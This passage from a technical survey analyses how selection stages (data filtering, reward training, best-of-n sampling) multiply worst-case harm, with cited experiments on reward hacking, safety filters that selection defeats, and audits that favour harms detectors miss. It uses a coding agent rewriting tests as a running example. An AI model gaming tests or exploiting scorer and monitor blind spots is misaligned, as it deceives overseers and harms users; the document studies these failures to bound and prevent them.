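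In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n, expected true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So quality can still fall after an early gain, and if it does, it won't recover at a larger n.

The main experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A large reward model stood in for true quality, and much smaller models, trained on its preferences, supplied the flawed scores. In some runs true quality rose and then fell. In others the flawed score was so misleading that not selecting at all worked best. A separate test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a score altered to be wrong only for the top 5%. From about n = 50, a gentler selection method with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more true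 reward than best-of-n. The density ratio explains why such a small region matters, because it implies that best-of-50 takes 92% of its answers from the top 5%.

Block's earlier paper with Huang proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible method even with an ideal n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead measures success by how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one, and on that measure best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal. According to both papers, though, best-of-n can exploit the scorer's mistakes when n is too large. In a stack, the quantity to tune is the combined selection from all stages that use the score, but the person who chooses n at sampling time may not know how much selection the earlier stages applied.

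#### Selecting robot actions

Khattar and colleagues measured safety directly in experiments with a simulated robot. A model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The robot then carried out the first five steps of the best sequence before choosing again. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predicting simulator, such as random errors of about 10 cm in object positions or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 test cases ten times each for every combination of error and number of proposed sequences.

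On average, more candidates still helped a little. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the same change raised safe completion to 49.8% and cut violations to 4.5%. The simulator's errors therefore removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

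Some tasks became much less safe with more candidates. In a group of difficult tasks near people, where the simulated arm was over-responsive, going from 30 candidates to 75 raised violations from 10% to 18% of runs and lowered safe completion from 82% to 70%. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, and the banana figures come from only ten runs each. A repeat of the first comparison, with 18 runs per case, showed a similar pattern.

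A safety filter didn't solve the problem. The researchers took saved decisions from runs with noisy object positions and considered only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. Choosing the highest-scoring one led to an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions that they left out of the five-candidate count because none of the candidates looked safe. Still, the filter can't remove harmful actions that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and a larger pool contains more of them.

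The increase is far smaller than the density cap allows, since choosing among 75 candidates could make an unsafe action up to 75 times as common. The caps for separate decisions multiply, so the cap for a full run is too large to be useful. A run of 200 steps contains 40 decisions, which puts its cap at 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, so only measurement can show how safe the complete behaviour is.

### Sampling after training on the same score

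In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI ran an early test of whether best-of-n adds a further gain when the model has already been trained to do well on the same score. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, first by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and used it both for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and for best-of-n with 4, 16 or 64 answers.

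People preferred best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same imitation model 68% of the time, and preferred the model with reinforcement learning to plain imitation 58% of the time. Combining the two brought no significant benefit over best-of-n alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main systems. In such a case the extra stage weakens the guarantee without significantly improving the results.

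This may be partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model, rewarding it for the share of tests its answers passed. On one benchmark, the chance that a single answer passed every test rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 answers did so fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. A second benchmark showed the same pattern. Training had made some correct solutions so rare that a later stage would almost never have them to select from.

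Evidence from image generation is mixed. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites a study by Wang and Ying that compared an image model trained with reinforcement learning against best-of-n sampling from the original model. The trained model's advantage shrank or reversed when n was large. In another study the paper cites, one image from a trained model matched or beat best-of-n.

These results mean that the rule for perfect copies, under which the two stages act as best-of-nm, can't predict the benefit of sampling from a model after reinforcement learning. The caps on harm may still multiply, because the same training can make an exploit more common and so easier for best-of-n to find.

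A KL budget shared between training and sampling also treats a nat of divergence from each as equivalent, which is a separate error from adding the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, using a more trusted reward model to score both. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had generally improved less and over-optimized less than best-of-n.

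Some newer methods train a model for best-of-n sampling. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, because the sampler will choose among them. Bagirov and colleagues train for the highest reward among k answers and report gains of up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods. A safety test of such a model has to include the sampler, because users see only the answers it selects, and these may be more or less harmful than a single sample.

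Replacing the scorer between rounds can also help. In simulations of repeated training from human preferences, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization decreased in later rounds as the reward models became more accurate, although the improvement levelled off after three rounds. A new scorer can correct some of the errors that the previous stage exploited, but it doesn't change the product of the density caps.

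None of these experiments measures harm across filtering, fine-tuning and sampling together. The studies of training plus sampling report people's preferences, rewards or tests passed, and the robot study measures safety but applies only one selection step. *Countdown-Code* comes closer. Khalifa and colleagues counted cheats after filtering, imitation and reinforcement learning, but did not then apply best-of-n. Running best-of-16 on their imitation models, with the program's own test as the score, would measure the combined harm, since their separate check of the arithmetic already identifies every cheat.

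## Choosing an overall quantile and dividing it among stages

A developer who knows the cap for every stage can multiply the caps, but still has to decide how large a product is acceptable. That depends on two numbers. B is an upper limit on the base's expected cost, and T is the highest expected cost the developer will tolerate in each of the finished system's answers. Since the final expected cost is at most B/Q, the developer can guarantee T by choosing

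Q ≥ B/T.

This is the rule f = c/r from *Embedded Agency*, applied to a whole stack. If harm has a base rate of at most 0.00001 and the developer tolerates a rate of 0.001, Q must be at least 0.01, so the product of the caps can be at most 100.

No value of Q is safe for every base, because the smallest Q the rule allows rises with B. If B is greater than T, the rule requires a Q above 1, which is impossible. In that case even plain imitation is too risky, and the developer needs a better base.

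If a system can cause several kinds of harm, Q must satisfy the rule for each of them. Suppose a coding agent's base rewrites tests 2% of the time and reveals a password 0.001% of the time, and the developer tolerates rates of 10% and 0.1%. The first harm requires Q ≥ 0.2 and the second only Q ≥ 0.01, so the more common, milder harm sets the limit. If the developer makes the test files read-only, only the second limit remains, and the allowed product rises from 5 to 100.

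### Estimating the base's risk

B usually has to be estimated by testing. If a share b of the base's responses is harmful, the chance that N independent responses are all harmless is (1 − b)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/N. Showing that harm is no more common than one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 responses with none harmful. If one of the 300,000 is harmful, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 100,000. To allow for one harmful response and still show a limit of one in 100,000, a developer has to plan for about 474,000 responses from the start.

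Substituting 3/N for B in the rule shows how much selection a clean test supports. The largest allowed product of caps is

T·N/3.

At T = 0.001, 3,000 clean responses allow no selection, 30,000 allow selection by a factor of 10, and 300,000 allow a factor of 100. These figures assume each response is either harmful or harmless. If a harmful response can cost up to M, the limit on expected cost is 3M/N. If cost has no ceiling, a clean sample does not limit expected cost.

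The responses also have to be independent and cover the same mix of requests that users will send. A thousand answers to each of 300 prompts don't count as 300,000 independent samples, because a prompt that provokes harm may not be among the 300. Even if none of the 300 provokes harm, up to 1% of other prompts could.

People can't read 300,000 answers closely, so an automatic detector has to do most of the checking. If the detector catches a share d of harmful answers, the limit becomes 3/(dN), and a detector that catches 80% raises the required sample to 375,000. The developer also has to measure d. A detector that catches all of 300 known harmful examples could still miss about 1% of similar ones, and it may do worse on harms that nobody thought to include. A larger sample won't help with a kind of harm that the detector always misses. Reviewers also have to check false alarms by hand,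 and a detector that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about 300 of them in 300,000 answers.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a stated tolerance for expected harm into a cap, β. It needs a safe model, a more strongly optimized model, and a sample of the safe model's responses with their recorded harms. The method limits each response's probability to β times its probability under the safe model, rescales the results, and raises β step by step. At each step it estimates the new expected harm by weighting every recorded response by its density ratio and adding one imaginary response with the largest possible weight and harm. It stops raising β before the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

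If the sample contains no harm, only the imaginary response contributes to the estimate, and the largest allowed density ratio is about T·N. This is three times what the 3/N rule allows, because the method controls harm on average over possible samples, while the 3/N rule holds with 95% confidence. The method has a larger advantage when the sample contains harmful responses. It gives them little weight if the optimized model rarely produces them, whereas the product bound assumes that selection favours them. The guarantee weakens if replacing one recorded response would change the chosen β substantially, and the practical version approximates some of the weights.

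In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues had a model propose sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because fewer proposals were wasted. A cap can therefore improve performance, but a tolerance of 0.6 is hundreds of times looser than 0.001, and the experiment involved no rare harms.

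### Tolerance for many outputs

A tolerance for each answer has to shrink as the number of answers grows. If a developer accepts a total expected cost of L over n answers, and the costs of separate answers add up, then T = L/n and the rule becomes

Q ≥ nB/L.

Suppose B = 0.00001 and the developer accepts one expected harmful answer in total. The product of the caps can then be at most 100 for 1,000 answers and at most 10 for 10,000. At 100,000 answers the developer can only imitate the base, and beyond that even the base is too risky.

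L also limits the probability of at least one harmful answer, even if the answers aren't independent. A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any harmful answer in 1,000 should set L = 0.05, which reduces the allowed product to 5. Harms that need a combination of answers require a separate limit, because their cost isn't the sum of the costs of individual answers.

The amount of testing also grows with deployment. To support a product of m, a clean test needs 3mn/L responses. If m = 100 and L = 1, that is 300 test responses for every answer the system will ever give. This is unrealistic for a widely used system, so the developer has to select less, accept more harm, or make the harm impossible in some other way, as with the read-only test files.

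### A three-stage pipeline

Take B = 0.00001 and T = 0.001 again. A filter keeps the best 10% of answers to every prompt, so its cap is 10. A model learns from these answers and then goes through reward training with a cap of 20, which in the ideal case corresponds to a KL penalty of about 0.33 for rewards between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the model uses best-of-16. With perfect imitation, the caps multiply to

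10 × 20 × 16 = 3,200,

and the bound on the harmful rate is 0.00001 × 3,200 = 0.032. This is 32 times the tolerance. The pipeline has about 11.6 bits of selection and the tolerance allows 6.6, so the developer has to remove five. Dropping a single stage isn't enough. The product would still be 320 without the filter, 200 without best-of-16 and 160 without the reward training.

The redesigns also need an allowance for training error. If the stages before a training error have a combined cap of m₁ and those after it have a combined cap of m₂, the extra harm e that training introduces must satisfy

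e ≤ T/m₂ − m₁B.

| Design | Product of caps | Bound without training error | Largest allowed e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% filter, reward training capped at 20, best-of-16 | 3,200 | 0.032 | None |
| 20% filter, imitation, best-of-20 | 100 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 20% filter, imitation, best-of-10 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 2% filter, imitation, one answer | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| No filter, reward training capped at 5, best-of-16 | 80 | 0.0008 | 0.0000125 |
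| Best-of-100 from the untrained base model | 100 | 0.001 | No training |

The 20% filter with best-of-20 meets the tolerance only if the model copies its data perfectly. Halving the number of draws frees half the tolerance for imitation error. The 2% filter leaves ten times as much room for this error, but its model learns from a tenth as many examples and will probably copy them less accurately.

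Even an allowance of 0.0005 is far too small to guarantee with Pinsker's inequality, so the developer has to measure how often the trained model does harm.

### Dividing the selection among stages

Every split with the same product has the same worst case if training is perfect, so the developer can choose between splits on other grounds. One is the score gained. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction q, the model copies the result perfectly, and best-of-n uses the same score. The average rank of the final answer then falls short of the top by

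Q·n/(n + 1), where Q = q/n.

With Q = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.5 percentage points if the filter does all the selecting and 0.99 if best-of-100 does. The filter's shortfall is smaller because it is an exact quantilizer, but the answers rank very near the top either way.

The choice of score usually matters more. A data filter has to judge examples before anyone knows what users will ask, while a sampling stage can run the user's own tests on each candidate. If those tests are the better guide to quality, sampling should get the larger share. A stage that doesn't improve the answers should get no share. In *WebGPT*, for example, reinforcement learning added no significant benefit to best-of-64. Selecting on a score may not even raise that score. Carey's quantilizers selected on the flawed score in Video Pinball, but he found no clear trend in it as q fell.

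The total compute needed depends on how much the model is used. Suppose training needs 10,000 examples. Keeping 20% of the candidates means generating 50,000 answers, and keeping 1% means generating a million. Replacing a 20% filter and best-of-20 sampling with a 1% filter and one answer per request therefore requires 950,000 more answers before training, but 19 fewer for each request. Beyond 50,000 requests, the stricter filter requires fewer answers in total.

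Selection at sampling time is easier to reverse. If new tests double the estimate of B, the allowed product falls from 100 to 50, and the developer can switch from best-of-20 to best-of-10 immediately. Undoing a strict filter requires building a new dataset and training again. The cap of Prinster and colleagues also applies while the model runs, so a developer can use the same two models at different tolerances without retraining.

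However, a developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how many answers its users draw. If users are likely to use best-of-16, the factors from the earlier stages should multiply to about 6 at most, and this still gives no guarantee if someone draws 1,000.

Some caps are also much easier to check. For best-of-n, an auditor needs only the number of draws, because the cap is n whatever the scorer does. For a filter, the auditor needs the number of answers before and after filtering for each prompt. The cap for reward training assumes that training reached its ideal distribution, which real training doesn't do. In the original pipeline, the reward stage has the largest and least reliable cap, so it is the first stage to remove or weaken.

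#### Safety filters

A filter that rejects unsafe answers does not necessarily leave room for stronger selection afterwards. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that draws n answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. The safety model lets some unsafe answers through, and choosing by score can make them much more common among the answers returned. If 1% of the original model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

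High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues prove that even when the share of unsafe answers that pass and the average errors of the safety model and the scorer are arbitrarily small, the system will return an unsafe answer almost every time if n is large enough and the unsafe answers have the highest scores.

A safety filter therefore raises the combined cap on later stages only for the harms it detects. Suppose it passes 90% of all answers but only 1% of those with a known kind of harm. With B = 0.00001 and T = 0.001, the cap would be 9,000 if that were the only harm. For a harm that always gets past the filter, the cap falls from 100 to 90.

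Wachi and colleagues also show that limiting how far the selected distribution moves from the filtered one, measured by the average density ratio under the selected distribution, bounds harm regardless of n. As with KL divergence, limiting an average gives weak protection against rare harm. If 0.00001 of the filtered answers are unsafe and the average ratio is 100, their bound is about 0.031, while capping the largest ratio at 100 gives a bound of 0.001.

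The sampling method they propose is safer than this bound suggests. It limits scores to a fixed range R, then gives more weight to answers with higher scores. Their formula implies that no answer can become more than 1 + R/β times as probable, where β controls the strength of selection. With R = 1 and β = 1/19, the cap is 20, so the method could replace best-of-20 in a stack. But it can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has let through, and with some scorers it may make them more probable.

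### When plain imitation is best

The rule Q ≥ B/T sets the lowest Q that a developer can use, and a higher one may be better. When hidden reward is never positive, the value Carey's theorem guarantees is the expected score minus k/Q, where k limits the expected hidden loss under the base. Consider a stack that uses one score throughout. Write S(Q) for the average score of the top fraction Q, and u(Q) for the score at the cut-off. Discarding a few more of the lowest-scoring answers raises the average score in proportion to S(Q) − u(Q), but it also raises the limit on hidden loss. The guaranteed value increases only if

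S(Q) − u(Q) > k/Q.

This is why the best guarantee in the earlier coding example, with k = 1, came at Q = 0.6. At that quantile, the answers that would be cut next score 1.55 below the average, which is less than 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

The best Q depends on how bad a harmful answer is. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, harm has a base rate of 0.00001, and each harmful answer cancels M points of score. Then k = 0.00001·M, and the best Q is √(2k), up to a maximum of 1. For M = 5 the best Q is 0.01, and for M = 500 it is 0.1. Once M reaches 50,000, the best Q is 1, which is imitation, but its guaranteed value is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 at that point, so the developer might as well not use the system.

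Imitation is a better option when the base's answers are already good and differ little. If scores run only from 0.9 to 1, selection can gain at most 0.05 on average. Imitation is then best once M reaches 5,000, where its guaranteed value is still 0.90.

### Whether a safe quantile leaves enough capability

Some critics doubt that a quantilizer can be both safe and useful on difficult tasks. A 2022 post listed in *Quantilization* argues that a system that copies a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Stronger selection makes both outcomes more likely. The post suggests that a language model selected for extraordinary expertise might imitate a brilliant scientist or a deceptive AI posing as one.

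The product bound shows when the two aims conflict. Let c be the base probability of a useful answer. Selection with an overall quantile Q can raise this probability to at most c/Q, so a system that nearly always gives a useful answer needs Q no larger than about c. Safety requires Q ≥ B/T. Both conditions can hold only if

B ≤ c·T.

If one base answer in 100 is useful and T = 0.001, the harmful rate must be at most 0.00001, which the developer could show with 300,000 clean samples. If one answer in a million is useful, the harmful rate must be at most one in a billion, and showing that would take three billion.

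MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer and might reduce cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such a plan has very low probability under the base distribution. But a plan that really cures cancer is also extremely rare among the things people do, so the same restriction makes it hard to find. MIRI mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that would limit the system's effects only in a chosen domain, allowing stronger optimization elsewhere. The designer would then have to know in which domain harm could occur, but quantilizers are most useful when nobody knows this.

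In the discussion of the 2022 post, one participant replied that the statistical trade-off is probably unimportant compared with the danger that the base isn't safe. On this view, quantilizers are for tasks that need little selection from a base that is already safe. The formula partly supports the reply, because B and c are properties of the base and don't depend on Q. A better base that raises the useful share from one in a million to one in 100 allows a harmful rate 10,000 times higher. An undetected flaw in the base can do just as much damage. If a model behaves well in tests but badly in a situation they leave out, the estimate of B is wrong and the calculation fails.

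The objection still holds for tasks where the best available base almost never succeeds. If ordinary attempts succeed at least one time in 100, a Q of 0.01 can be enough, and the quality of the base matters more than the limit on selection.

A developer can also divide a difficult task into steps that the base often completes well. If a task has six steps and one attempt in ten succeeds at each, a quantile of 0.1 per step could be enough. As in Taylor's two games, this limits the rise in expected cost to tenfold only if the total cost is the sum of the steps' costs. If harm can come from a combination of steps, the limit is a millionfold, the same as for selecting one complete attempt in a million.

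## Measuring risk again between stages and capping the total

A developer doesn't have to pay the full product of caps if a new test can replace some of them. In the three-stage pipeline, the filter and the reward training have a combined cap of 200. With a base rate of 0.00001, the fine-tuned model's harmful rate could therefore be as high as 0.002, and best-of-16 raises this bound to 0.032. Now suppose the developer tests the fine-tuned model itself and shows, with 300,000 clean answers, that its harmful rate is at most 0.00001. That model becomes the new base, and only the sampling stage still counts:

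0.00001 × 16 = 0.00016.

This bound is 200 times lower than the inherited one. It also accounts for imitation error, because the test measures the model that training produced. But a small test may not help, since 1,000 clean answers would give a bound of 0.003, which is worse than the inherited 0.002.

The developer could test the final answers instead. Showing a rate of at most 0.00016 takes 18,750 clean final answers. Each is the best of 16, so the model still has to write 300,000 answers, but the detector checks far fewer. However, the result holds only for one scorer and one number of draws. A test of the fine-tuned model covers any scorer and any n, so a developer who later switches to best-of-4 already has a bound of 0.00004.

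Some methods are designed to get more information from each sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method combines classical rare-event estimation with steering, which pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour. Rare-event estimation usually samples from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely each query is to produce the harm. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and the paper's forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. Both methods can reduce the sampling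 a test needs, but a forecast assumes that the trend continues, and a steered model may never produce a harm that the steering doesn't encourage.

### What can spoil the new measurement

A test counts only the harms that its detector recognizes. If the detector's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a tolerated failure rate α into the share of answers that an automatic judge should flag at that rate:

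false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × α.

Suppose the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 0.1% of harmless ones. At α = 0.001 it would flag about 180 answers in 100,000, compared with 100 if none were harmful. At α = 0.00001 it would flag about 101, which nobody could distinguish from the baseline of 100 without checking the flagged answers by hand.

The share of harm the judge misses is also hard to estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels. But if harm occurs once in 100,000 answers, 1,000 human labels will probably include no harmful answers. So the estimate of missed harm has to come from a separate set of known harmful examples.

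A worse problem arises when the detector shares the score's errors. Suppose a model does harm at a rate of 0.001 and the detector catches 90% of it. Reward training then penalizes flagged answers until only the undetected 10% of the harm is left, at a rate of 0.0001. Testing with the same detector turns up no harm and gives an upper limit of about 0.00001 on the harmful rate. Dividing by the 90% catch rate doesn't correct that limit, because the detector catches none of the remaining harm. Best-of-16 could then raise the harmful rate to 0.0016, ten times the bound calculated from that limit.

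Experiments by Wachi and colleagues show why the detector should be separate from the pipeline. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 714 prompts chosen to provoke harm. The safety model Llama Guard filtered the answers, a reward model picked the best of the rest, and a separate classifier judged the result. With one reward model, the share of chosen answers that the classifier called unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, it fell to 6.8%. An audit that used Llama Guard would have reported no unsafe answers, because every chosen answer had already passed it. The separate classifier also makes mistakes, so these percentages are estimates.

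The measured rate also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose 0.1% of test prompts ask about one obscure tool, and the model answers 1% of those harmfully and all others safely. The overall rate of harmful answers is 0.00001. If the tool becomes popular and 2% of requests ask about it, the rate rises to 0.0002, and the bound after best-of-16 rises from 0.00016 to 0.0032. Prinster and colleagues note that their method has the same limitation, and suggest monitoring for changes in the prompts and recalibrating in response. A developer can also measure a separate limit for each kind of prompt and recalculate the average as the mix changes.

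#### Repeated audits

A developer whose model fails an audit will usually retrain it and test again. Repeating this until a version passes selects on the audit result. A version with a true harmful rate of one in 100,000 has about a 5% chance of passing an audit that requires 300,000 clean answers. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Prinster and colleagues point out that choosing the most strongly optimized model that still looks safe favours models whose estimated risk is too low. Their method avoids this by including the choice of cap in the calculation behind its guarantee.

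A simple correction is to decide in advance how many versions to test and divide the 5% error allowance among them. For 20 versions, each needs about 600,000 clean answers instead of 300,000. Doubling the test is worthwhile given the risk it removes, but it corrects only for versions that pass by luck.

Repeated audits also select for harms that the detector misses. Suppose that one retrained version in 20 has a harm the detector always misses, and the others have a visible harm at a rate of two in 100,000. A version with the visible harm passes only about 0.25% of the time, while one with the invisible harm always passes. If the developer keeps retraining until a version passes, there is about a 95% chance that it has the invisible harm. Larger tests make this worse, because they reject more of the versions with visible harm. For the final check, the developer needs a different detector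 that isn't used to guide the retraining.

### Lowering the risk in every round

Better detection might also rescue schemes that repeat selection many times. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski objects that iteration destroys the risk bound, then suggests a possible answer. Each round would very probably produce systems that are better at judging the next round's candidates, so the process could reject catastrophes that the previous round could only hedge against by optimizing less. If the risk fell fast enough from round to round, the total risk might be negligible, but he says he doesn't know how to show that it would fall that fast.

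A comment on the post suggests a specific requirement, that each new system should have perhaps half the chance of catastrophe of the last. Its author admits to not having worked out how the risk accumulates. The product bound makes this easy to check. Let r be the risk among the candidates in one round. Selection at quantile q can raise it to r/q. If better judgement then multiplies the risk among the next round's candidates by h, the worst-case risk changes by a factor of

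h/q

per round. Halving the risk before selection (h = 0.5) therefore only offsets a selection of the top 50%. At q = 0.1, the bound still grows fivefold each round. Starting from candidates with a risk of 0.00001, it passes 1 after eight rounds of halving, compared with five rounds without any improvement. To stay level, the risk before selection has to fall to a fraction q of its previous value every round.

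Keeping the risk constant from round to round isn't enough if the number of rounds is unlimited, because the chances of catastrophe add up. The total stays small only if the risk after selection keeps shrinking from one round to the next. If h = q/2, each round's risk is half the previous one's, and the total can't exceed twice the first round's. With q = 0.1 and an initial risk of 0.00001, the first round's bound is 0.0001 and the total is at most 0.0002. But the risk then has to fall 20-fold between one selection and the next.

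The comment can be read as applying the halving to the selected system, in which case this stronger condition holds and the scheme works. But the condition is hard to check, because a test that demonstrates half the risk needs twice as many clean samples. After ten halvings, a test that began with 300,000 samples would need about 300 million. The comment instead relies on the earlier systems to estimate the risk, and concedes that one bad estimate in the chain could be catastrophic. It also proposes stopping when the process can't find a system better than all the previous ones. This rule is useful even if the halving doesn't work, because the product bound stops growing when selection stops.

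The same comment proposes reducing the initial risk by drawing candidates from close variations on a trusted system, so that only catastrophic modifications matter. Closeness is hard to define for this purpose, because a variation that gives nearly all the same answers could still recommend a disastrous way to judge the next round.

### A cap against the original base

A developer can also limit the total directly, however many stages came before. Let p be the original base and f the distribution of the fine-tuned model. For each request, the program draws an answer y from f and accepts it with probability

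min(1, p(y)/(Q·f(y))).

If it rejects the answer, it draws a new one from p and returns that.

An answer can reach the user in two ways. The probability that the program draws y from f and accepts it is the smaller of f(y) and p(y)/Q. If R is the overall probability of rejection, the probability that y comes from the second draw is R·p(y). The total is

min(f(y), p(y)/Q) + R·p(y) ≤ (1/Q + 1)·p(y).

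Each answer is therefore at most 1/Q + 1 times as probable as under the original base. To cap the total at 100, a developer would set Q = 1/99.

The table applies this to the earlier coding example with Q = 0.1, assuming training produced a model that rewrites the test 70% of the time.

| Action | Original base | Fine-tuned model | With the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the test | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
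| Fix the bug and add more tests | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Fix the bug | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.135 |
| Fix part of the bug | 0.35 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Report the bug and change nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |

The cap lowers the expected cost from 35 to 10.5 and the expected score from 9.6 to about 6.5. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to the base has nearly the same expected cost, 10, but an expected score of 8.8. The cap scores lower because half of its answers are ordinary draws from the base. Its advantage is that the proof holds for any f, so nobody needs to know how the fine-tuned model was produced. The proof therefore covers imitation error, reward training that missed its ideal distribution, and traits that passed through a filter unnoticed. Like the product bound, it doesn't cover harms that need a combination of answers.

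The second draw has to come from p, because redrawing from the untrusted model would raise the limit on the ratio. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) describes an algorithm with almost the same acceptance rule, where the trusted model never saw a given copyrighted work. That algorithm redraws from the untrusted model until an answer passes, so the largest ratio is 1/Q divided by the share of draws accepted. The program in the table accepts half of its draws, so redrawing this way would raise the limit from 10 to 20 and the chance of a rewritten test to 40%. If it accepted only 1% of draws, the limit would be 1,000.

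#### What the cap requires

The program needs the probability of the complete answer under both models. If the base is a collection of human work, nobody can calculate p(y), so the developer must substitute a model trained on that work and measure that model's harm. The probabilities must also match how the program samples, including any setting that removes unlikely words. If the model reasons before answering, the program can apply the cap to the reasoning and answer together, which also limits the answer.

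The cap works badly for long answers. If the fine-tuned model makes each token in a typical answer 5% more probable than the base model does, a 500-token answer becomes about 40 billion times as probable. Almost any consistent change in style will therefore exceed a cap of 100, and the program will return base answers nearly every time. The cap is most practical for short outputs, such as a choice among a few actions.

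*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies a limit token by token to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books. At each step, the method blends the predictions of a safe model and a more capable, risky one, staying as close to the risky model as a budget allows. It saves unused budget for later tokens. In tests on six pairs of models, it removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models, while keeping the text nearly as fluent and accurate as the risky model's. When a small safe model was paired with a 70-billion-parameter risky one, generation took about 10% longer.

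Their main guarantee limits KL divergence, which protects only weakly against rare harm, but they also prove a version that limits the largest probability ratio. A total cap of 100 on that ratio would be tight, since spreading it evenly over 500 tokens lets each token become only about 0.9% more probable. The basic method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. He and colleagues trained a new safe model to match a popular family of risky ones, and built a slower alternative that works on individual bytes.

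Best-of-n sampling after the cap can multiply the ratio again, by up to n. With Q = 0.1 the cap is 11, so choosing the best of 16 capped answers allows a ratio of 176. The developer can avoid this by applying the cap last. The program picks the best of n answers from f, then accepts it with probability min(1, p(y)/(Q·n·f(y))). Since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as probable as under f, the probability of picking and accepting y is still at most p(y)/Q, and the total ratio is still at most 1/Q + 1. This method rejects more answers, because the formula divides by n even when best-of-n raised an answer's probability by less. The cap also does not account for selection by users who regenerate answers.

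### Pessimistic sampling

Other methods select more cautiously where the score is likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues proposed InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n that discards answers scoring below a cut-off and gives the rest a weight that increases linearly with their score. The sampling method of Wachi and colleagues applies the same formula after a safety filter. In the ideal case, both methods therefore have a cap of 1 + R/β regardless of how many candidates are drawn, where R is the range of scores and β sets the strength of selection.

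This does cap the density ratio, but only relative to the model that supplies the candidates. If the method's cap is 20 and that model has already been through a filter with a cap of 10 and reward training with a cap of 20, the cap relative to the original base model is 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000.

The method's main guarantee is that, for a fixed β, expected quality can't fall below a certain level however many candidates the program draws. That level depends on the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary answers, which barely changes if the scorer overrates a rare harmful answer. If the scorer's root-mean-square error is 0.05, its mean squared error is 0.0025, and overrating one answer in 100,000 by a full point adds only 0.00001. The guarantee can therefore hold even if a rare harm becomes many times more common.

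In tests on school mathematics, InferenceTimePessimism mostly prevented damage from a poor scorer. With the smallest scorer, which made best-of-8,192 less accurate than a single draw, accuracy stayed about level. With the largest scorer, accuracy rose by 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from best-of-n. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each comparison.

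In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this approach is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, including good ones. Their method, caution, changes the score instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unfamiliar, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score and then run ordinary best-of-n.

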